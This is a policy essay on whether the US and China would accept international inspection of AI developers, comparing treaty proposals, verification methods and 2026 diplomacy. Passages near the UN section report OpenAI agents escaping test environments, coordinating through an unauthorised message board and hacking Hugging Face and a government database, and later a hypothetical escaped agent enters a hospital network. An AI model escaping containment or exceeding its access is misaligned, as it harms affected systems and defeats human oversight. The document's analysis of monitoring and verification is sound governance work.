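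Private companies also dominate AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. An American or Chinese regulator may sincerely want to know whether a company is taking risks, and could do much of the inspecting itself. This is the best practical argument for a lighter international role in the leading countries, much as Euratom's inspections make the IAEA's light coverage of France less worrying. But other countries would have to trust a regulator whose government wants its own companies to win.

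The critics' preferred alternatives don't support exempting the leaders. Afina and Lewis suggest learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, and Horowitz and Kahn add the International Civil Aviation Organization. A drug regulator examines any company bringing out a new drug, however large, and aviation standards apply to the countries that build most of the world's airliners. If AI is more like medicine or aviation than like nuclear weapons, the most advanced developers should expect the most scrutiny.

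### Would a country be safer outside the treaty?

Countries held to stricter rules than others are tempted to stay out or leave. India stayed outside the NPT and North Korea announced its withdrawal, and both built nuclear weapons. Each government could believe that its own weapon made an attack on it less likely, whatever the harm to everyone else.

The same reasoning seems to fail for AI accidents. A country that leaves an AI treaty and builds its own frontier model is still exposed to an accident in California or Beijing. It also adds another place where an accident could start. Suppose each country that develops frontier AI has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a worldwide accident, independently of the others. With two such countries, the chance of at least one accident is:

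1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0 percent

If a third country leaves the treaty and joins them, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 percent

The third country has increased the danger to everyone, including itself. The 2 percent is only an illustration, but the risk rises with any figure above zero.

The argument is a little too strong, because a country's own AI might protect it from some accidents. AISI notes that defenders with access to the most capable models can use them to prepare for attacks, and a country with its own model would not depend on a foreign company for that access. This might help against a model that was breaking into banks, but it would help much less if no one could control the most capable systems, including the country's own.

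Countries also leave treaties for reasons other than avoiding accidents. A government might want economic growth, better weapons or the status that India gained, and might accept another two percentage points of a danger nobody can measure in return for benefits it can see. So the argument shows that leaving would be unwise for a country that mainly fears accidents, but not that countries would stay.

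The countries that stayed would also get less from an unequal AI treaty than from the NPT. Japan accepts nuclear inspectors partly because South Korea does too, and each is safer knowing that the other has no secret weapons programme. Under an AI treaty that exempted the leading countries, Japan and South Korea could confirm that neither was taking reckless risks, but they would learn nothing about the American and Chinese companies whose models were months ahead.

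Leaders who are racing each other may see the shared danger differently. On the same figures, if the United States stopped alone, the yearly risk would fall from about 4 percent to 2 percent, and China would take the lead. If both stopped, the risk would disappear. Each would therefore want to know that the other had stopped before stopping itself. American officials might also believe that their own developers pose a 1 percent risk and China's 5 percent. In that case, winning the race could look safer, and Chinese officials could reason the same way.

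Much depends on how large the leaders think the danger is. If they put it at 20 percent a year, a technological lead would hardly be worth having, but at a tenth of a percent most governments would probably keep going. Stewart's point about agreeing on the threat is most relevant here, because two governments can both worry about accidents and still disagree about how much advantage to give up to avoid them.

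The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the United States and China were still racing, though each voiced concerns about the risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from that July, discussed Kimi K3 mainly in terms of how the United States could keep its advantage. The American lead averages seven months, so a U.S. government that paused alone for that long could expect to lose it.

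## Which proposed AI regimes would spare the leading states?

Proposals for international AI oversight rarely exempt the leading states openly, but several would spare the United States in practice because they punish countries by cutting off advanced chips or AI models, and the United States controls much of the supply of both. The most detailed draft would bind the United States and China to the same limit as every other member, but either could stop an inspection of a suspicious site.

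### Five questions about each design

The nuclear-weapon states are lightly inspected largely because of the details of their agreements, such as who lists the sites open to inspection. How closely inspectors could examine American and Chinese AI companies would depend on similar details. Four proposals are detailed enough to compare on these points.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that don't meet its standards. According to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2023 that countries accept controls in return for access to capable models.

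In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans. MIRI believes that such AI could wipe out humanity. After counting arms control mechanisms, Andersson Sundén and colleagues sketched a new inspectorate.

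In the table, "not specified" for the agency refers to Belfield's plans for the agency itself and the chip agreement.

| Question | AI agency with a chip agreement | Access bargain | US-Chinese halt | Three-layer inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does a limit bind? | Developers in member countries, through common standards | Not specified for the leaders | All members, including the United States and China | Treaty members, but the limit is not specified |
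| Who lists the sites? | Companies report large data centres to their governments | Not specified | Each government, which must list every cluster above a set size | Not specified |
| Who chooses which to inspect? | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody needs to choose among listed sites, since all have continuous checks; the United States and China must both approve inspections of suspected sites | Automatic triggers, requests from governments, and routine visits to the most important sites |
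| What may a government exclude for national security? | Not specified | Not specified | No listed site, but sensitive ones may get less physical access | Not specified |
| Who can block a finding? | Not specified | Not specified | The United States or China | Not specified |

Three of the four proposals leave open what a government could exclude and who could block a finding. These gaps are understandable in early sketches, but negotiators would have to fill them, and the result would probably favor the leading states. Those states would have the most bargaining power because an AI treaty would achieve little without them.

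### Cutting off chips

Belfield's agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models. It would help countries agree on safety standards, then check whether companies followed them. The checks would start with companies' published documents, then move to remote monitoring and finally to trial visits to data centres.

Under the accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expects this to be a strong incentive to comply, because chips go out of date within a few years and a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long.

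The agency would check American companies, since it would concentrate on the five to ten largest developers in the world. But the penalty, cutting off chip sales, works much better against countries that import chips. If the agency found that both Saudi Arabia and the United States were letting companies skip required safety tests, the members could stop selling chips to Saudi Arabia, and its data centres would soon fall behind. They could hardly do the same to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and Taiwan, which manufactures them, depends on American military support.

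China would probably be outside the agency. Belfield thinks a group of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to existing chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Being outside would prevent China from buying the best chips, but it would also leave inspectors with no access to the second most important AI state.

Belfield accepts that critics may see the chip agreement as creating an unfair divide like the one in the NPT. He replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales, and the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access by proving its compliance. This reasonably answers the complaint that the scheme is hostile to China, but it doesn't explain what would happen if the United States failed to comply.

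The same paper also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project with the leading companies. Belfield argues that several democratic governments would make safer decisions than one government or a private company, partly because they would be under less pressure to race. However, the governments that ran the agency would also own the project that most needed inspecting, so a Japanese official who wanted to report a safety failure might be reporting on Japan's own investment.

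*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) mentions a similar proposal called Chips for Peace, in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier developers at home, share the benefits of AI, and enforce export controls together. The American government would have duties too, but the other members would be allies with strong reasons to avoid a dispute with it.

### Sabotage for rivals, controls for everyone else

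Another strategy relies on the leading states to restrain each other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, using methods that could range from secret cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would also work to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors.

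This resembles the nuclear combination of deterrence and non-proliferation. But unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage could stop a dangerous AI project before anyone finished it, so it might prevent some accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

A government has to know what it is sabotaging. Suppose Chinese intelligence sees a large American data centre double its electricity use. The company might be training a much more powerful model, or it might have gained a lot of customers. If China mistakes new customers for a training run and sabotages the data centre, it could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, but that doesn't make them easy to identify. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a mistake, so even rivals that rely on deterrence have a reason to want some inspection of each other.

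### Offering access in return

Scharre's bargain is closer to the original purpose of the IAEA, which helps countries with nuclear medicine and power as well as inspecting them. The proposed regime would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trains very capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful uses such as scientific research.

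*The IAEA Solution*, a mathematical study, explains why such a bargain can hold without a world government to enforce it. The lagging country agrees not to pursue one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. However, when the benefit of being first is very large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is the right size.

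It's less clear that AI access would be valuable enough to trade. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that he liked the idea of sharing AI's benefits but couldn't see why the market would fail to spread them. A country that wants a nuclear power station needs years of expert help, while a hospital in Kenya may only need an internet connection to use an AI model.

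The offer also loses value if anyone can download a similar model. In July 2023, when the leading laboratories were keeping their best models private, Scharre pointed out that a single leak could make a controlled model impossible to recall. Since then, Chinese companies have published models only months behind the frontier.

The article doesn't say whether an outside body would license or inspect American data centres. If none did, the Kenyan government would accept monitoring at home and gain access to an American model, but learn nothing about how safely the company had trained the model.

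Controls could also make AI use harder to oversee. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict downloadable models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unauthorised tools and providers with little oversight. He cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud computing regions, and only 30 had regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with AI chips, and all other countries had 52. For many governments, a downloaded model is therefore one of the few ways to run AI without depending on a foreign company.

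Gomes also wants an international body like the IAEA, but with safeguards built into the chips that run open models. This could give poorer countries more independence than Scharre's bargain, although they would still rely on foreign chips.

### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should judge countries' AI regulation instead of inspecting their companies. Countries that met the standard would receive a certificate, and those that failed would face trade restrictions. They modelled the proposal on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering.

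*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that such bodies check whether countries have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. Each country's own regulator inspects the companies closely. That protects company secrets better than admitting foreign inspectors, and it lets a small international staff cover many countries.

Certification applies the same rules to the United States as to every other country, but they would be harder to enforce against it than against a small exporter. If American regulators ignored a failed safety test at an AI company, the organisation could refuse to certify the country. Other members would then have to restrict trade with the world's largest supplier of advanced AI, which might hurt their own businesses more than the American company. Restricting trade with a small exporter would hurt them much less.

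The proposal also covered only civilian AI. Trager and his colleagues wanted military arms control too, but expected slower progress there and hoped civilian rules would provide a testing ground. That choice was practical in 2023, but it would leave a large gap in the leading states, because a government could move its most powerful model out of the organisation's remit by placing it in a military programme.

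### A limit on the leaders

MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that computer chips perform. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller projects would not.

The ban would affect the leaders most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The leading states would therefore keep their existing models, much as the nuclear powers kept their weapons in 1968, but unlike those powers they would have to stop building more advanced ones.

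Every government would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover small companies as well as large ones. Governments would have 120 days to submit their first list and would update it at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues considered letting governments volunteer chips for monitoring but rejected the idea because they thought China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. This is a good reason not to copy the voluntary offer agreements, under which other countries learn nothing from a site's absence from the list.

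Military and intelligence data centres would be on the list too. National security would not exempt a site from inspection, but at the most sensitive ones inspectors might have less physical access and rely more on sensors and automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see even this difference as unfair.

The draft divides control much less equally. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which controls the inspectorate. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, while the French government would have no similar say over training in California.

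A practical argument for giving the two countries this role is that they have most of the computing capacity and would have to give up the most, and a small council can act quickly. They would also pay for the inspectorate's regular budget. The IAEA inspects so few American plants partly because of its budget, and that reason would not apply to the new inspectorate. But other countries would have to trust two rivals not to make convenient deals with each other.

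### What a veto would do

The Council's members would have to agree on any new action, which could strengthen or weaken oversight depending on what was proposed. If a company wanted to train a medium-sized model, either China or the United States could stop it by refusing, so disagreement would lead to caution. But the United States could also block an inspection of a hidden data centre that China suspected was in Nevada, and the rule would then protect the country under suspicion.

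If both countries agreed to an inspection, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country could face up to 20 such visits a year. These are strong powers, but the United States could block their use on its own territory.

The history of chemical weapons suggests this danger is real. According to Wasil, Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher action at the UN Security Council after the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, had suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

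Scher and colleagues try to limit the damage by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort. The inspectorate would have to give both countries everything it collected, which they could combine with satellite images and other intelligence. Even if the United States stopped the Council from declaring a violation, Chinese officials would still see the evidence and could reconsider their own restraint.

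Whether the two countries would want such a limit depends partly on how they see the danger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker discussing MIRI's draft says that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. If leaders believed that, they would have less reason to cheat.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, finding no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The ban on chemical weapons fits this pattern, since the United States and Russia still had nuclear weapons. The paper suggests reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but could take some power away from national governments. If no single country controlled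 the monopoly, there would be no separate leading state to exempt.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate that would make some inspections automatic to avoid vetoes. It would have three layers. A global network would continuously collect information on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and investigate anything odd. Certain signs of unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection without any government having to accuse another.

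Triggering inspections automatically would help smaller countries most. Suppose Portugal noticed that an American data centre was using far more power than its owner had reported. The Portuguese government might keep quiet to protect its relationship with Washington. With an automatic trigger, the power readings would start the inspection, and no government would have to accuse the United States.

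But somebody would still have to decide what counts as unusual. If the trigger were too sensitive, inspectors would keep visiting companies that had only installed new cooling equipment, and if it were too loose, a government could learn the threshold and stay just below it. The leading states could also weaken the system by withholding the voluntary data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the triggers and access rules for later work, and do not discuss national security exclusions or say who could overrule an inspection.

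Their inspectorate would also struggle to hire people. They estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Because AI changes quickly, the inspectors would also need to keep revising their methods. An underpaid inspectorate might manage to inspect a small university cluster but miss a clever deception by a leading company, so the leading states could escape effective inspection even if the treaty didn't exempt them.

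### Checking a data centre without taking its secrets

AI companies fear that inspectors could steal their models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors need to confirm both that large computing clusters are being used as declared and within the rules, and that nobody is using such clusters without declaring it.

Checking a declared use would begin with the company's own records of the model, data, code and chips used in each large job. The company could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that would expose any later change without revealing the contents. This would stop the company from inventing a more innocent record after questions arose.

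Inspectors would then take measurements that the company didn't control. Devices on the cables could record what the chips sent to one another, and sensors could measure the building's power use. To protect the secrets, a small, jointly guarded group of computers could repeat parts of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. This resembles the closed box experts designed for checking Russian and American plutonium.

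Power use can reveal work that is missing from the records. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and each busy chip uses 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. The company declares that 70,000 chips are answering customers' questions and the rest are switched off. The inspectors therefore expect the building to use about 70 megawatts, but their meter shows 90:

(90,000 kW − 70,000 kW) ÷ 1 kW per chip = 20,000 chips

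The reading doesn't prove that the company is secretly training a model, because the cooling system might be faulty or the estimate poor. But the inspectors now have a precise question to ask, without having looked at any code.

Some rules would be easier to check than others. At least with the methods of 2025, chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to run one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables, so that a company could serve its customers but not easily train a large new model.

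It is much harder to tell whether a finished model is doing something dangerous, such as helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models probably weren't capable enough for this gap to be serious. That judgement is already outdated. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies wanted the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). A limit on training alone would now miss much of what worries these employees.

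Inspectors could also use the same methods to check safety tests. If a treaty required companies to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors could confirm that the company had tested the real model and reported the true score. Baker and colleagues warn that this wouldn't show whether the test was any good. A company could therefore follow the rule and still release a dangerous model.

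### How much of this works today?

Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around both the checks built into chips and the devices attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. Even repeating a calculation exactly is difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results each time. The two sides would also have to trust the measuring devices, a problem that the plutonium experts never fully solved.

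Inspectors under an AI treaty, like IAEA inspectors, would have to consider that a government might be helping a company lie. They would therefore need stronger checks than a national regulator does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats treaty inspection and national regulation separately.

Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance sooner, because they need little new technology. They could also help to find secret data centres. A company would find it harder to keep hundreds of engineers quiet than to fool a power meter. AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could start by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would avoid waiting for new devices, but the companies would have to reveal much more.

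War on the Rocks describes how American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over inspections for a nuclear test ban, partly because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have given more assurance but also opportunities for spying. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it limited large training runs but not what companies did with the finished models.

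Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also start with the two leading countries in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They discuss how to turn shared safety commitments into specific claims that each side can check. They group the methods as oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and say these are at different stages of development. Finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

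### One data centre under two agreements

The owner of an American data centre with 100,000 H100 chips might use it to train frontier models and to do some work for the US military. An AI version of the American voluntary offer agreement would treat that data centre very differently than MIRI's draft would.

Under voluntary-offer terms, American officials would first decide whether to put the site on a list. They could leave it off because of the military work, and inspectors would then have no right to enter. If they did list it and the AI agency selected it, inspectors could install the power meter and check the company's records, but they would have no limit to enforce. If the company declared that it was training the world's most powerful model, inspectors could only verify the declaration.

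The government could also withdraw the site before a sensitive project began. It would notify the agency, the inspectors would leave, and the company could start training. At the end of the year the agency could correctly report that all the chips under inspection had either stayed in their declared use or left by the agreed procedure.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States would have to declare the site because it holds far more chips than the threshold of 16. The inspectorate would monitor it continuously. Moving chips elsewhere would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, so the company could not empty the building just by giving notice. The military work might justify keeping foreign inspectors out of some rooms, but the inspectorate would still have to check what the chips in them were doing.

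The checks would need to be continuous because a site this large could break the limit very quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If 100,000 chips worked equally efficiently, they would take:

730 days × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.12 days, or 2.8 hours

The IAEA tries to detect missing weapons-ready plutonium within a month. An inspector who checked for banned AI training runs once a month could miss more than 200 of them.

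Now suppose the power meter shows that 20,000 chips are doing unexplained work. At the same speed, they could reach the limit in about 14 hours. Under voluntary-offer terms, inspectors could ask the company to correct its records, and the government could take the site off the list if the questions became awkward. Under MIRI's draft, the inspectorate could require the owner to switch the chips off if inspectors could no longer tell what the chips were doing. The company would then have to show that its work was allowed.

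The United States could veto that order, since each Council member may overrule the inspectorate. China would still have the power readings and could threaten to restart its own training unless the United States gave a good explanation. Japan would be in a weaker position because the draft guarantees the full inspection data only to the United States and China, so Japan would depend on what the Council chose to share.

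## Would the leading AI states accept inspection?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its AI developers, and the American government had rejected international control of AI outright. The two governments had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. American companies were letting government institutes test some of their models, on terms that resemble a voluntary offer agreement.

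### The 21-country statement

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission made the clearest request for inspection on 22 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted AI companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards, verify compliance, and convene governments when AI reaches agreed capability levels. The request was cautious, since a government could sign it without agreeing to admit inspectors.

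Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the new body would have no access to most of the world's AI compute. Japan and India probably didn't stay out to avoid inspectors, because neither hosts any of the leading developers.

France seemed to want both oversight of AI and frontier models of its own. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that countries should be able to audit AI models instead of depending on a few private companies. He also said that France intended to compete in building frontier models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day France, as president of the Security Council, chaired the Council's first meeting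 on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Recent accidents had made the subject more urgent. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health statistics database.

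### What Washington and Beijing told the UN

President Trump addressed the General Assembly on the day the 21-country statement came out and, according to Global Times, ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

This was a settled position. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the UN in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump's main reason seems to be competition. He said he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according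 to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

China was more welcoming, at least in public. At the Council meeting, its representative called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that early on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House the same day, Xi urged AI safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

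However, China gives up little by supporting global governance while the United States refuses to take part. Chinese officials don't yet have to decide whether foreign inspectors could enter a Huawei data centre or question engineers at Moonshot AI. China also didn't sign the 21-country statement, which mentioned verification. Its nuclear record is another reason for caution, since it chooses which plants to offer for IAEA inspection and stopped reporting its civil plutonium after 2016.

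Some of the companies that inspectors would visit went further than the American government. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, asked the Council for systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and faster reporting of incidents. In the 1960s, by contrast, much of the resistance to nuclear inspection came from fears that it would harm industry.

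### A channel for reporting incidents

The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, which are much narrower commitments than inspection. The Chinese government announced the dialogue after a summit in Beijing in May, but Washington made no similar announcement at first, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel in September.

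The United States and China described their dialogue a little differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says it is on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, which Washington said both leaders had agreed to use. China's State Council still called it an AI dialogue, as the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The difference in wording matters little, but the governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, and they had not published a definition.

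In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents also did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a common understanding, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

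Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network. American officials would first have to learn about it, probably from the company. Their government would be responsible for the incident and would also decide whether it was serious enough to report. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion. A prompt call would help, but they would have no right to check the company's records.

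The channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so it would not have carried a warning to Australia about the OpenAI agent. An ally can expect some warnings without it, but a country such as Brazil or Kenya would have less reason to expect them.

Even a simple communication channel between rivals has some value. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency.

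### What came of the November round

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. He made the remarks before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The summit's results were modest. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what the minimum should be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI as it was. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation.

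AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that a human should be involved before either country launches a major military operation. That promise is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

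The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention minimum guardrails or the promise on military operations. Neither government's published remarks on the meeting mention inspection.

Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

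### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of the technology. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

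The G20 is a sensible place to try, because all six large countries missing from the September statement belong to it. But it usually works by consensus, and the United States has already asked it to leave AI alone. Britain may have to choose between a weak text and a stronger one that the United States won't sign.

"Independent checks" is the part of the compact closest to inspection, but the phrase could mean anything from an auditor the company hires to a team of foreign inspectors. American companies might accept a British tester more readily than a Chinese one, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already tests their models. Britain is easing the pressure on its own lawmakers. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

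### Do AI companies already work on voluntary-offer terms?

The leading AI states already accept inspection to a large extent, although companies make the offers instead of governments. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its AI testing institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's testing institute, AISI, has similar arrangements, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested one model from each company before its release.

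In a typical test, the institute's staff give the model difficult tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and try to talk it out of refusing harmful requests. They usually work through a connection to the company's servers, which lets them question the model without copying it. They report problems to the company, which can fix them before deciding whether to release the model.

The institute chooses its tests, but the company decides which models to offer, when, and how much access to give. The company could withhold a model that it uses only for its own research, much as the United States can leave a facility off its eligible list. The institute would then be unable to test the model while the company might be using it to design the next one.

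A company can also offer a model late. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, as Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Sixty UK lawmakers thought this broke an international commitment Google had made the year before, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. No outside body could settle the dispute or order Google to delay the release.

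Voluntary testing has advantages over the nuclear offers. Testers examine some of the world's most capable models, whereas the IAEA's inspectors in the United States see one plutonium vault. A company also has a practical reason to cooperate, because the testers may find a flaw before criminals do. But foreign governments get little assurance from tests they can't attend, particularly if the company and the testing institute don't publish the full results.

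As far as the public record shows, Chinese companies have no comparable arrangement with the American or British institutes. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published it. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, but its own officials run the assessment, and much of it concerns political content.

### What METR learned from Anthropic

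A review published on 20 October 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn when a company cooperates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means pursuing goals the developers didn't intend.

In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But METR attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for calling the risk low could disappear even if the company's precautions stay the same.

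METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Without an outside reviewer, readers would have had a more favourable picture.

METR explained its conclusions better than the IAEA does in the nuclear-weapon states. It said why it agreed and where it had doubts, while the IAEA publishes a one-sentence conclusion about all five countries and keeps most of the detail confidential.

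METR had no legal power, though, to demand files that Anthropic refused to share, make Anthropic improve its monitoring, or require a similar review at a competitor. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that embarrassed it. If other companies see only the embarrassment, they may be less willing to invite reviewers, which is a good reason to make reviews compulsory.

### Laws that companies cannot decline

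The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to giving foreign officials a right to inspect American and Chinese developers. It applies to companies anywhere that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models that could pose large-scale risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of these. The developers must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

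The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. If necessary, it can require access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

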